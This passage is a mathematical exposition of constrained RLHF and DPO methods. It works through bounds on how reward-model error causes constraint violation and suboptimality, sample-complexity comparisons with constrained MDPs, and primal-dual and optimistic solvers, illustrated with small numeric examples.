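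Borderline responses also have to appear in the comparisons often enough. If the reference policy seldom produces them, the developer would have to add them deliberately. Latham and Moharrami's estimation bound still holds then, because it applies to any fixed way of choosing the pairs, as long as $s$ is computed for the pairs that annotators see.

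## How reward error becomes suboptimality and constraint violation

With high probability, the fitted rewards $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are within $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ of the respective true rewards for every prompt and response. The developer then solves the constrained problem as if the fitted rewards were true. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Latham and Moharrami bound the resulting errors with a certificate, a pair of inequalities that hold for whatever multiplier the solver returns. The developer can compute both bounds after training.

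### An example with two responses

In a simple example, one prompt has two possible responses. Response $a$ has a target reward of 1 and a constraint reward of 0, and response $b$ has the reverse. The reference policy picks each half the time, the KL weight is 0.5, and the constraint threshold is 0.6. A policy's average constraint reward equals its probability of choosing $b$, so it satisfies the constraint only if it chooses $b$ at least 60% of the time.

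Without the constraint, the best policy chooses $b$ 12% of the time and has an objective of 0.717. The best permitted policy chooses $b$ exactly 60% of the time and has an objective of 0.390. The multiplier that produces this policy is $1+0.5\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx1.20$.

Suppose the constraint reward of $a$ is fixed at zero, so the developer only has to estimate that of $b$. If the estimate is 1.2 instead of 1, the solver returns a policy that chooses $b$ half the time, because $1.2\times0.5=0.6$ meets the threshold. The estimated violation is zero, but the true violation is $0.6-0.5=0.1$. The suboptimality is about $-0.11$ because the policy gains target reward by breaking the constraint.

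If the estimate is 0.8, the solver raises the probability of $b$ to 75%. This policy more than meets the true threshold, but its objective is 0.205 below that of the best permitted policy. An error of the same size therefore causes either a constraint violation or a loss of target reward, depending on its sign.

### Bounding the violation

Let $W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2]$ be the true average constraint reward of a policy and $\hat W(\pi)$ the estimated one. The developer may give the solver a threshold of $J_{\min}+\tau$ instead of $J_{\min}$, where $\tau=0$ is the ordinary choice. For a multiplier $\lambda$, let $q$ be the Gibbs policy built from the fitted rewards, and let

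$$h=\hat W(q)-J_{\min}-\tau$$

be the solver's residual, the amount by which the estimated average exceeds the solver's threshold. It is negative if the solver stopped too early, and zero if the solver finished and the constraint binds.

No single constraint reward is off by more than $\varepsilon_2$, so no average of them can be either. Therefore $W(q)\ge\hat W(q)-\varepsilon_2=J_{\min}+\tau+h-\varepsilon_2$, and

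$$\text{constraint violation}\ \le\ [\varepsilon_2-\tau-h]_+.$$

With $\tau=0$, the violation is at most the constraint-reward error plus the solver's remaining shortfall. Suppose the estimate for $b$ is 1.2 and the solver stops at $\lambda=0.6$. The policy then chooses $b$ 36.4% of the time, and its estimated average is 0.436, so the developer sees an estimated violation of 0.164, while the true violation is 0.236. More solver steps would remove the estimated 0.164, but the other 0.073 comes from the error in the estimate for $b$. That part grows to 0.1 when the solver finishes, because the policy then chooses $b$ more often.

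The bound holds even though the developer chose $q$ using the same data, because the radius covers all responses at once. Covering all responses also makes the bound loose. It allows a violation of 0.2 for the finished solver, but the actual violation is 0.1 because the policy chooses the misjudged response only half the time.

### Bounding the suboptimality

The first section showed that the Gibbs policy beats every other policy on the combined reward by exactly $\eta$ times a KL divergence. Apply this to the fitted rewards, with the best permitted policy $\pi^*$ as the competitor:

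$$\hat J(q)+\lambda\hat W(q)-\hat J(\pi^*)-\lambda\hat W(\pi^*)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_xD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|q).$$

Here $\hat J$ is the objective with the fitted target reward. It differs from the true objective by the average of the error $e_1=r_1-\hat r_1$, so substituting and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}e_1-\mathbb{E}_qe_1-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_xD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|q)}_{\text{target part}}+\underbrace{\lambda\big(\hat W(q)-\hat W(\pi^*)\big)}_{\text{constraint part}}.$$

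This is the decomposition for a single reward from the previous section, with a new term for the constraint.

For the constraint part, the best permitted policy meets the true threshold, so its estimated average is at least $J_{\min}-\varepsilon_2$. The learned policy's estimated average is $J_{\min}+\tau+h$ by definition, so it exceeds the best permitted policy's by at most $\varepsilon_2+\tau+h$.

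For the target part, one can drop the KL term, which never increases the total, and get a bound of $2\varepsilon_1$. Keeping it gives a better bound when the error is small. For any policy $\pi^*$, a standard inequality for the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}e_1-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|q)\ \le\ \eta\log\mathbb{E}_q\,e^{e_1/\eta}.$$

The right-hand side involves only the learned policy. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_qe_1$ leaves the logarithm of an exponential average of a centred variable, which Hoeffding's lemma bounds by the square of the variable's range. The range here is $2\varepsilon_1$, and the result is $\varepsilon_1^2/(2\eta)$. Together,

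$$J(\pi^*)-J(q)\ \le\ \min\Big\{2\varepsilon_1,\frac{\varepsilon_1^2}{2\eta}\Big\}+\lambda(\varepsilon_2+\tau+h).$$

When the solver finishes with $\tau=0$, the second part is $\lambda\varepsilon_2$. If the constraint doesn't bind in the estimated problem, the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero and only the target part remains.

Latham and Moharrami also sharpen the part of the bound that comes from error in the target reward, using the spread of the errors within each prompt instead of their largest size. A target-reward error that is the same for every response to a prompt therefore adds nothing to the bound, but such an error in the constraint reward still counts.

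The theorem in the first version of the paper was weaker because it covered the Gibbs policy built from the *true* rewards and the learned multiplier, which nobody can deploy without knowing the true rewards. When the estimate for $b$ is 1.2, the deployed policy chooses $b$ 50% of the time and violates the constraint by 0.10, while the policy in the old theorem chooses $b$ 42% of the time and violates it by 0.18.

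The old bounds also multiplied the statistical error in the constraint by $1+B(1+R)/\eta$, where $R$ is the largest multiplier the solver may use. This factor is about 8 when $B=1$, $\eta=0.5$ and $R=2.66$, and it does not appear in the new violation bound.

The initial version claimed the first finite-sample guarantees for offline constrained preference learning, but the revision credits Wachi and colleagues' SACPO with earlier statistical bounds. Anyone citing the paper for being first, or for its original theorem, should check which version they have.

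### Why the target part shrinks faster

Both radii shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The target part eventually depends on the square of its radius, so it shrinks like $1/N$. The constraint part is proportional to its radius, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The next table shows the same pattern in the two-response example. The middle column is for the problem without the constraint, when the target reward of $a$ is overestimated. The right column is for the problem with the threshold of 0.6, when the constraint reward of $b$ is underestimated.

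| Size of the error | Loss from the target error | Loss from the constraint error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0034 | 0.205 |
| 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.085 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.039 |

Halving the target error cuts the loss to about a quarter, while halving the constraint error cuts it to slightly less than half. The latter ratio approaches one half as the constraint error shrinks.

This is because the objective is flat at an unconstrained optimum. Error in the target reward moves the policy a distance of order $\varepsilon_1/\eta$ from the optimum, and near the optimum the loss grows with the square of that distance. A binding constraint instead holds the policy at a point where the objective would still increase if the threshold were lowered. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the rate of that increase. Error in the constraint reward shifts the constraint boundary, which raises or lowers the objective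 in proportion to the shift.

In the constrained version of the example, an error in the target reward doesn't change the policy. With two responses and one prompt, the constraint fixes the probability of $b$ at 60%, so overestimating the target reward of $a$ by 0.2 only raises the multiplier from 1.20 to 1.40. With more responses or prompts, several policies can meet the constraint, and an error in the target reward can result in a worse one.

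When the KL weight is small, the faster rate appears only after many comparisons. The quadratic bound is smaller than $2\varepsilon_1$ only if $\varepsilon_1<4\eta$, so for $\eta=0.05$ the radius has to fall below 0.2. With the explicit constants from the previous section and the same 10-feature example, guaranteeing that radius takes about a million comparisons. With fewer comparisons, the guaranteed bound on the target part also shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the guaranteed radius, so the faster rate may well appear earlier in a simulation.

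### What a small Slater margin does

The multiplier converts an error in the constraint reward into a loss of target reward, so the same error causes a larger loss when the multiplier is larger. The cap from the first section, $\lambda^*\le(g(0)-J(\tilde\pi))/\rho$, grows as the Slater margin $\rho$ shrinks. In the example, the policy that always chooses $b$ exceeds the threshold by 0.4, so $\rho=0.4$. Its objective is $J(\tilde\pi)=-0.347$, which gives a cap of $(0.717+0.347)/0.4\approx2.66$, while the true multiplier is 1.20.

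How closely the multiplier follows the cap depends on why the margin is small. If the developer raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the margin falls to 0.1 and the cap quadruples to 10.6, but the multiplier rises only to 2.10. The two responses have very different constraint rewards, so a modest increase in $\lambda$ pushes the policy almost entirely onto $b$.

The multiplier does grow like $1/\rho$ if the margin is small because the responses barely differ. Suppose $b$ has a constraint reward of 0.1 instead of 1, and the threshold is 0.05. The best permitted policy chooses $b$ half the time, the margin is 0.05, and the multiplier is 10. Underestimating the constraint reward of $b$ by 0.01 then lowers the objective by 0.059, compared with 0.007 in the original example.

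This can happen when every available response has nearly the same safety score and the threshold falls within that narrow range of scores. The solver must then change the policy a lot to gain a little safety, so a small error in the scores can cause a large change in the resulting policy.

### Moving the threshold

The certificate allows any $\tau$, so the developer can choose which of the two errors to protect against. For a solver that finishes on a binding constraint, and with $A$ as shorthand for the target part, the bounds are:

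| Threshold given to the solver | Constraint violation at most | Suboptimality at most |
|---|---|---|
| $J_{\min}-\varepsilon_2$ | $2\varepsilon_2$ | $A$ |
| $J_{\min}$ | $\varepsilon_2$ | $A+\lambda\varepsilon_2$ |
| $J_{\min}+\varepsilon_2$ | 0 | $A+2\lambda\varepsilon_2$ |

Latham and Moharrami analyse the second and third rows. The first row follows from the same derivation with a negative $\tau$. Lowering the threshold by $\varepsilon_2$ guarantees that the true optimum $\pi^*$ is feasible in the solver's problem, so the suboptimality bound no longer contains the multiplier.

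The third row guarantees exact feasibility. To keep that guarantee with a finite number of solver steps, Latham and Moharrami return a multiplier for which the estimated average is at or slightly above the raised threshold. The residual then adds a little to the suboptimality but can't cause a constraint violation.

In the example, a radius of 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. The results depend on the estimate:

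| Estimated constraint reward of $b$ | Threshold used | Chance of $b$ | Multiplier | Violation | Suboptimality | Bound on suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.10 | −0.110 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.241 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% | 1.94 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.387 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 66.7% | 1.12 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.449 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 80% | 1.69 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.677 |
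| 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% | none | 0 | 0.737 | none |

With the estimate of 1.2, raising the threshold removes the violation but adds about 0.085 of suboptimality. The exact decomposition gives the same number, with a constraint term of $1.12\times(0.80-0.72)\approx0.090$ minus a KL term of 0.005. Raising the threshold adds more suboptimality when the estimate is correct, because the developer can't tell that the precaution was unnecessary.

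The suboptimality bounds in the table are much larger than the actual values because they allow for overestimating the learned policy's safety while underestimating the best policy's. That can't happen in this example, since both policies depend on the same estimate for $b$. It is more plausible when the two policies rely on different responses.

With an estimate of 0.8, the raised threshold leaves no slack because only a policy that always chooses $b$ reaches an estimated average of 0.8. No finite multiplier produces that policy, so the solver would keep raising $\lambda$ forever.

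Suppose some policy's true average exceeds the threshold by $\rho$. Estimation error can lower its estimated average by up to $\varepsilon_2$, and raising the threshold removes another $\varepsilon_2$ of slack. At least $\rho-2\varepsilon_2$ remains, so Latham and Moharrami require $\rho$ to be more than twice the radius $\varepsilon_2$. In the example, $\rho=0.4$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.2$, so the unlucky estimate leaves no slack. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the estimates of 1.0 and 1.2 leave some slack with the same true margin.

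The developer doesn't know $\rho$, but can check whether the policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted constraint reward has an estimated average above $J_{\min}+\varepsilon_2$. If it does, that policy also exceeds the true threshold with high probability. Otherwise, it is still possible, given the data, that the true problem has no slack. For example, with an estimate of 0.8 and a radius of 0.2, the true constraint reward of $b$ might be 0.6, and then always choosing $b$ would be the only permitted policy.

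Guaranteeing zero violation by this standard takes a lot of data. In the previous section's example, with 10 features and rewards between $-1$ and 1, a margin of 0.4 requires a guaranteed radius below 0.2, which takes about a million comparisons. The margin cannot exceed 2 on this scale, so with fewer than about 39,000 comparisons the condition fails for every threshold.

Replacing $\varepsilon_2$ with the policy-dependent margin $b_2(\pi)$ from the previous section is less conservative but harder to compute. In the example, only the estimate for $b$ is uncertain, so the policy must meet the threshold even if that estimate is 0.2 too high. With an estimate of 1.2, choosing $b$ 60% of the time is enough, and the loss of 0.085 disappears. With an estimate of 1.0, the policy chooses $b$ 75% of the time instead of 80%.

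### The price of exact feasibility when rewards are known

Theorists have compared allowing a small constraint violation with allowing none in constrained Markov decision processes. The agent moves through $S$ states and picks one of $A$ actions at each step. Each step earns a target reward and a constraint reward, both between 0 and 1 here. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count less, so the discounted total of either reward can't exceed $H=1/(1-\gamma)$.

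Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner knows both rewards but doesn't know where each action leads. It can ask a simulator for sample transitions from any state and action. They distinguish two goals. Relaxed feasibility means a suboptimality of at most $\varepsilon$ and a violation of at most $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility means a suboptimality of at most $\varepsilon$ and no violation. Ignoring logarithms, their algorithm needs

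$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ samples for relaxed feasibility},\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}\ \text{ for strict feasibility}.$$

The first figure matches the known data requirement for the unconstrained problem. The second is larger by a factor of $(H/\rho)^2$, so when the margin $\rho$ is one tenth of the largest possible total $H$, the data requirement is 100 times larger.

The algorithm gets these results by moving the threshold, as in the preference problem. For relaxed feasibility, it lowers the threshold by $3\varepsilon/8$, which creates slack even if the true margin is tiny. The multiplier can still reach order $H/\varepsilon$, which increases the number of solver iterations but not the leading order of the sample count. For strict feasibility, the algorithm raises the threshold by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\rho/H$ and has to estimate the constraint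 to about that accuracy.

The preference certificate implies the same separation. With the lowered threshold, bringing the violation below $\varepsilon$ requires $\varepsilon_2 \le \varepsilon/2$, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With the raised threshold, $2\lambda\varepsilon_2$ has to be of order $\varepsilon$. The multiplier $\lambda$ can be of order $1/\rho$, in which case the required number of comparisons grows like $1/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$.

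*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) extends the analysis to problems with too many states to list, where $d$ features describe the rewards and the transitions. Its general theorem requires an error of at most $\rho/6$ for the raised threshold to work, the counterpart of the condition $\rho>2\varepsilon_2$. The learner also chooses a small set of state-action pairs that covers the feature space well and queries the simulator only there, which isn't possible with a fixed set of comparisons.

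Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before it can observe what happens there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies this case for episodes of $H$ steps. Its algorithm underestimates the constraint cost of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. For strict feasibility, which requires zero violation, it compensates by tightening the cost limit. This guarantee covers the policy returned at the end, but episodes during learning may still break the constraint.

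| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, $S$ states | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$ samples |
| Simulator, $d$ features | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples | $d^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$ samples |
| No simulator, $S$ states | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$ episodes |

In all three rows, the factor $1/\rho^2$ appears only for strict feasibility. In the two simulator settings, the policy that satisfies the constraint is a mixture that picks one of the solver's policies at random, so individual policies may still violate the constraint. Latham and Moharrami's version covers a single policy. The KL penalty makes this possible because the Gibbs policy already randomises between responses. Without the penalty, the optimal policy for a given multiplier usually takes a single action in each state,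 and only a mixture can meet the threshold exactly.

### Which lower bounds carry over to comparisons

An upper bound on the data requirement may only reflect a wasteful algorithm, whereas a lower bound shows that every algorithm needs at least that much data on some problem. Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$ for strict feasibility, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. For the linear setting, the 2025 paper only conjectures that the dependence on $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ is tight. The 2026 online paper compares its strict-feasibility result with the simulator lower bound, but that bound is for discounted problems without a fixed end, so the matching exponents are good evidence of optimality for episodic problems but not a direct proof.

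Vaswani and colleagues explain their result with a choice between two actions. The first has target reward $H$ and a constraint reward that is $\rho$ below the threshold, and the second has target reward 0 and a constraint reward that is $\rho$ above it. The best permitted policy picks each half the time. If the learner underestimates the second action's constraint reward by $\varepsilon'$, it has to pick that action more often to meet the constraint under its estimate, and loses about $H\varepsilon'/(4\rho)$ of target reward. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, it needs an accuracy of about $4\varepsilon\rho/H$. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of that accuracy, which gives the $1/\rho^2$ factor.

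The formal theorem doesn't directly apply to constrained RLHF. It counts observed transitions in a problem with known rewards, whereas in Latham and Moharrami's setting a single response ends the interaction and the learner doesn't know the rewards. All three papers treat known rewards as a harmless simplification, and the two simulator papers justify this by noting that rewards are easier to learn than transitions. This is reasonable when the learner observes rewards directly, but comparisons are less informative, especially when reward gaps are large.

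The two-action argument can be redone with comparisons, though. In this version, the threshold is 0, $H=1$, and the reference policy chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often. Response $a$ has target reward 1 and constraint reward $-0.1$, and response $b$ has target reward 0. The constraint reward of $b$ is 0.1 in one world and 0.096 in another. In the first world, the best permitted policy chooses $b$ half the time. In the second, a policy must choose $b$ at least 51.02% of the time to meet the threshold, and in the first world such a policy would earn over 0.01 less target reward than the best permitted policy.

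A learner that guarantees zero violation and a suboptimality of at most 0.01 must therefore determine which world it is in. The only useful evidence is how often annotators judge $b$ safer than $a$, and the Bradley–Terry probability of that judgment differs by about 0.1 percentage points between the two worlds. By the standard information bound for distinguishing two hypotheses, the learner needs at least 1.3 million comparisons of these two responses to keep its chance of error at 5% in either world. In general, the required number grows like $1/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$, so this factor is also unavoidable for strict feasibility when the feedback consists of comparisons.

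This argument uses only two responses, so it doesn't show how the requirement must grow with the number of features or with poor coverage. It also assumes that no violation is allowed. If the developer tolerates a violation of 0.01, the learner doesn't need to tell the two worlds apart, because choosing $b$ half the time is acceptable in both. In the second world, this choice falls short of the threshold by only 0.002.

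## Choosing a solver and counting the human answers it needs

The bounds in the previous section hold for any multiplier the solver returns, so a developer can compare solvers by how quickly they shrink the residual $h$ and by what each step requires. With fitted rewards and a fixed dataset, a step requires only computing time. Some methods collect feedback during training, so each step also requires human answers.

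### Searching for one multiplier

Latham and Moharrami give two solvers for the one-variable problem. The simpler one, projected gradient descent, starts at $\lambda_0=0$ and repeats

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\operatorname{Proj}_{[0,R]}\Big(\lambda_t-\frac{h_t}{\hat L}\Big),\qquad \hat L=\frac{1}{4\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big(\max_a\hat r_2(x,a)-\min_a\hat r_2(x,a)\Big)^2.$$

Here $h_t$ is the current Gibbs policy's estimated average constraint reward minus the threshold. The projection keeps the multiplier between 0 and a cap $R$, which the developer computes from the fitted rewards. The cap must exceed the best multiplier of the *estimated* problem, so a cap that is high enough for the true problem may be too low. The constant $\hat L$ bounds how fast $h$ changes with $\lambda$.

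After $T$ steps, the constraint violation is at most $\varepsilon_2+\hat LR/(T+1)$. The second term bounds the shortfall $|h_T|$. Because $h$ changes by at most $\hat L$ per unit of $\lambda$, a step of $|h_t|/\hat L$ can't overshoot the solution, so the multiplier only rises and the shortfall only shrinks. Each of the first $T+1$ steps is therefore at least as long as the last one, $|h_T|/\hat L$. These steps cover a total distance of at most $R$, so $|h_T|\le\hat LR/(T+1)$.

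The matching bound on suboptimality doesn't contain $T$. If this solver stops early, the multiplier is too low, so the target reward is too high and the policy ends up on the unsafe side of the threshold.

In the previous section's two-response example, $\hat L=0.5$ and the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.96, then 1.200, then 1.2026. After these three steps the violation is about 0.00005. The bound, with $R=2.66$, guarantees a violation below 0.001 only after about 1,330 steps.

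The other solver, bisection, keeps one multiplier that is too low and one that is high enough, tests the midpoint, and discards the half of the interval that can't contain the solution. Latham and Moharrami run it on the previous section's raised threshold, $J_{\min}+\varepsilon_2$, and return the upper endpoint, which always meets that threshold. After $T$ halvings, the upper endpoint is at most $R\,2^{-T}$ above the solution, which adds at most $\hat LR^2\,2^{-T}$ to the suboptimality. In the example with $\varepsilon_2=0.2$ and correct estimates, the cap is 5.32 and 14 halvings bring this term below 0.001.

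Both rates assume that the solver computes every average exactly. If it estimates them from sampled responses instead, and the constraint reward has a standard deviation of 1, it needs about 10,000 samples for a standard error of 0.01. The fitted model scores these samples, so they need no human answers. Sampling noise is more dangerous for bisection than for a gradient method because bisection uses only the sign of $h$. One wrong sign near the solution makes bisection discard the half of the interval that contains the solution, and later halvings can't recover it. A gradient method can correct a noisy step with later ones.

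Bisection also requires a single constraint. With several constraints, the violation bound holds for each one separately, but raising one multiplier can lower the average reward on another constraint. Latham and Moharrami don't claim their $1/T$ or $2^{-T}$ rates for that case.

Their language-model experiment uses neither solver exactly as analysed. It adapts the step size by a rule of thumb and returns the average multiplier over the run. This average includes the early multipliers, which are too low. In the two-response example, the average of the first ten multipliers is 1.06, which gives a violation of 0.07, while the tenth multiplier is almost exact. When the example is run for 1,000 steps, as in the experiment, the violation falls to 0.0007, so averaging is mainly a problem for short runs.

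### Primal-dual DPO

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute its Gibbs policy exactly. DPO avoids that computation by training the policy directly on comparisons, but those comparisons must reflect the reward the policy should maximise. Here that is the combined reward $r_1+\lambda r_2$, and nobody has labelled pairs by it because the annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately.

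Du and colleagues found a way to use the separate labels. Let $\pi_{\text{help}}$ be the Gibbs policy for the target reward alone, which ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons estimates. Taking logarithms of the two Gibbs formulas and subtracting gives

$$\lambda\,r_2(x,a)=\eta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(a\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

The last term cancels when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, so

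$$P(a\text{ is safer than }a')=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(a'\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Training then adjusts $\pi_\lambda$ to make the recorded safety answers as probable as possible. Du and colleagues write this loss with the reference policy $\pi_0$ in every term, but $\pi_0$ cancels. The result is an ordinary DPO loss on the safety comparisons, with the helpful model as the reference and a KL weight of $\eta/\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=4$, that weight is 0.025. A larger multiplier lowers the weight, so the model can move further from the helpful one to fit the safety data.

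Du and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solutions as fitting two reward models and then maximising the Lagrangian. It needs two trained models instead of three. They ran the fixed-multiplier version on one 96 GB GPU, and report that *Safe RLHF* used eight 80 GB GPUs.

The full algorithm repeats this training for $K$ rounds and updates the multiplier after each one. To do so, it draws $N$ responses from the current policy and asks $M$ people whether each response is safe. It applies the inverse of $\sigma$ to the share of "unsafe" votes to get a cost for each response, averages these costs, and raises the multiplier if the average is positive. The developer must know an upper bound $\Lambda$ on the best multiplier, which Du and colleagues tune as a hyperparameter in practice.

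Both error bounds contain a solver term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, sampling terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/\sqrt M$, and terms for how well the comparisons cover the responses. The theorem limits each round's search to Gibbs policies with bounded rewards, but the experiments dropped this restriction.

The coverage terms are a serious obstacle for language. The theorem gives every prompt-response pair its own feature, so the bound grows like the square root of the number of pairs, and poor coverage increases it further. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses. The required number of safety votes per response grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs, but that logarithm is still about 5,300 for 512-token responses.

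Du and colleagues' claim that enough well-spread data brings the bound arbitrarily close to zero isn't quite right as printed. Comparisons carry no information about a shift that affects every response to a prompt equally, but the theorem measures coverage for single responses instead of differences between them. If the regularisation constant in the bound stays fixed, part of the bound remains no matter how many comparisons are collected. Increasing the constant as the dataset grows removes most of that remainder.

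### Why ordinary updates can cycle

Most practical training alternates small updates to the policy and the multiplier instead of solving for the best policy before each change to the multiplier. These are called primal-dual updates, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual variable. Each update uses the other variable's current value, so each variable can lag behind changes in the other.

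Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show this with one prompt and two actions. Action $y_0$ has a target reward of 1 and a constraint reward of $-0.7$. For $y_1$, these rewards are 0 and 0.3. The constraint threshold is 0, so a policy may choose $y_0$ at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already chooses it exactly 30% of the time, and the KL weight is 0.05.

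The best permitted policy is the reference policy. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the combined rewards are $1-0.7\lambda$ and $0.3\lambda$, which differ by $1-\lambda$. The Gibbs policy equals the reference policy only when that difference is zero, so the multiplier should settle at 1. Because the KL weight is small, a slight error in the multiplier changes the policy a lot. At a multiplier of 0.95, the Gibbs policy's probability of choosing $y_0$ is already 54%, compared with 30% at 1.

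Let $u$ be the log-odds of $y_0$ minus its value under the reference policy. With the step sizes of 0.6 that Li and colleagues use, the ordinary updates are

$$u\leftarrow u+0.6\,\big[(1-\lambda)-0.05\,u\big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+0.6\,(\pi(y_0)-0.3)\big\}.$$

Starting from the reference policy with a multiplier of zero, and updating both at once, arithmetic gives:

| Step | Multiplier | Chance of $y_0$ |
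|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 6 | 1.09 | 82% |
| 11 | 2.31 | 32% |
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 0 | 34% |

At step 6 the multiplier is nearly right, but the policy has drifted towards $y_0$ since the start. By step 11 the policy is nearly right, but the multiplier is more than twice its proper value, so the policy overshoots in the other direction. After about 30 steps both are close to where they began, and the cycle repeats. Li and colleagues plot the same kind of persistent oscillation.

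### What averaging can promise

The average over such a run can still satisfy the constraint. Each update adds the step size times the current violation to the multiplier, so the violations over the run add up to at most the change in the multiplier divided by the step size. The multiplier stays below 2.5 in this loop, so over 1,000 steps the average chance of $y_0$ can exceed 30% by at most $2.5/(0.6\times1000)$, or about 0.4 percentage points, even though some individual policies exceed it by more than 50 points.

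A proof also has to bound the error in the average objective, which is roughly proportional to the multiplier's step size. Smaller steps reduce that error but make the constraint average converge more slowly. A step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ balances these effects, which is where the $1/\sqrt K$ in primal-dual DPO comes from.

It also explains why Du and colleagues return one of their $K$ policies at random. A system that draws a new policy for every prompt has the same average constraint reward as the run, and the theorem covers it, but it has to store and serve up to $K$ language models. A developer who draws once and ships the result has a guarantee only on the average over possible draws. If half the policies exceed the threshold by 0.5 and half fall short by 0.5, the average violation is zero, but the shipped model has a 50% chance of violating the constraint by 0.5.

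Averaging the networks' weights doesn't solve this, because the resulting network generally doesn't produce the average of the original networks' output probabilities. Practitioners usually ship the last model, which the averaged guarantee doesn't cover.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues use an optimistic method to make the last policy converge. At every step, the method predicts the policy and the multiplier from recent values. It then updates the actual multiplier using the predicted policy, and the actual policy using the predicted multiplier.

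Their language-model code does this in one line of the multiplier update, which replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If the violation was 0.3 at the previous step and is 0.2 now, the update uses 0.1, so the multiplier rises more slowly while the policy is still moving towards the threshold.

When the solver can optimise over all policies with exact averages, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t)+(\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t)^2\ \le\ C\,q^{\,t-1}$$

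for some $q<1$ and a constant $C$. The error of the last policy shrinks by a fixed factor per step, with no averaging. The proof needs a Slater margin, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability. Here $\pi^*$ is the solution for the rewards that the solver was given.

For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the last policy is within some distance of the solution. That distance depends on the error in each network update and on the smallest response probability, which can't exceed one divided by the number of possible responses.

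The toy problem doesn't show that ordinary updates must fail. Near the solution, replacing the updates with their linear approximations gives the rate at which the swings grow or shrink:

| Updates in the toy problem | Multiplier step | Change in the swings per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, both at once | 0.6 | grow 2.3% |
| Ordinary, both at once | 0.1 | shrink 0.9% |
| Ordinary, multiplier reacts to the updated policy | 0.6 | shrink 1.5% |
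| Optimistic on the multiplier only | 0.6 | shrink 1.3% |
| Optimistic on both | 0.6 | shrink 5.8% |
| Exact Gibbs policy at every step | 0.2 | shrink 84% |

The ordinary simultaneous updates converge when the multiplier's step is below about 0.24, the KL weight divided by the variance of the constraint reward. Latham and Moharrami's rule would set the step to 0.2. At 0.6, even their gradient method with exact Gibbs policies would diverge. Updating the policy first and then the multiplier, as in Li and colleagues' general description of existing methods, also helps. The toy problem then converges even at 0.6, though slowly.

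The optimistic method's main advantage is that it tolerates larger steps and converges faster at them, which helps because a developer training a language model doesn't know the variance or how far each update moves the policy. The language-model experiment is also limited as evidence, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose aggressive learning rates that made the ordinary method unstable. They applied the correction to the multiplier but used a standard PPO update for the policy. The optimistic version ended up satisfying the constraint, while the ordinary one became less safe. A comparison with a well-tuned ordinary method would be better evidence for deciding whether to switch.

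### Three methods with other assumptions

Several other methods also have guarantees. Du and colleagues summarise the assumptions of three of them, but their own method competes with all three, so a developer who wants to rely on one should check its original theorem.

SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, trains on one criterion and then the other with a fixed multiplier. According to Du and colleagues, it assumes that the developer knows the best multiplier, and its bound has a term for the gap between that multiplier and the one used, which can be arbitrarily large because SACPO has no scheme for learning the best one. In practice, the developer can estimate the trained policy's average constraint reward with a fitted model, raise the multiplier if that average is too low, and train again. The repeated runs take more computing time, and the result is only as reliable as the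 fitted model.

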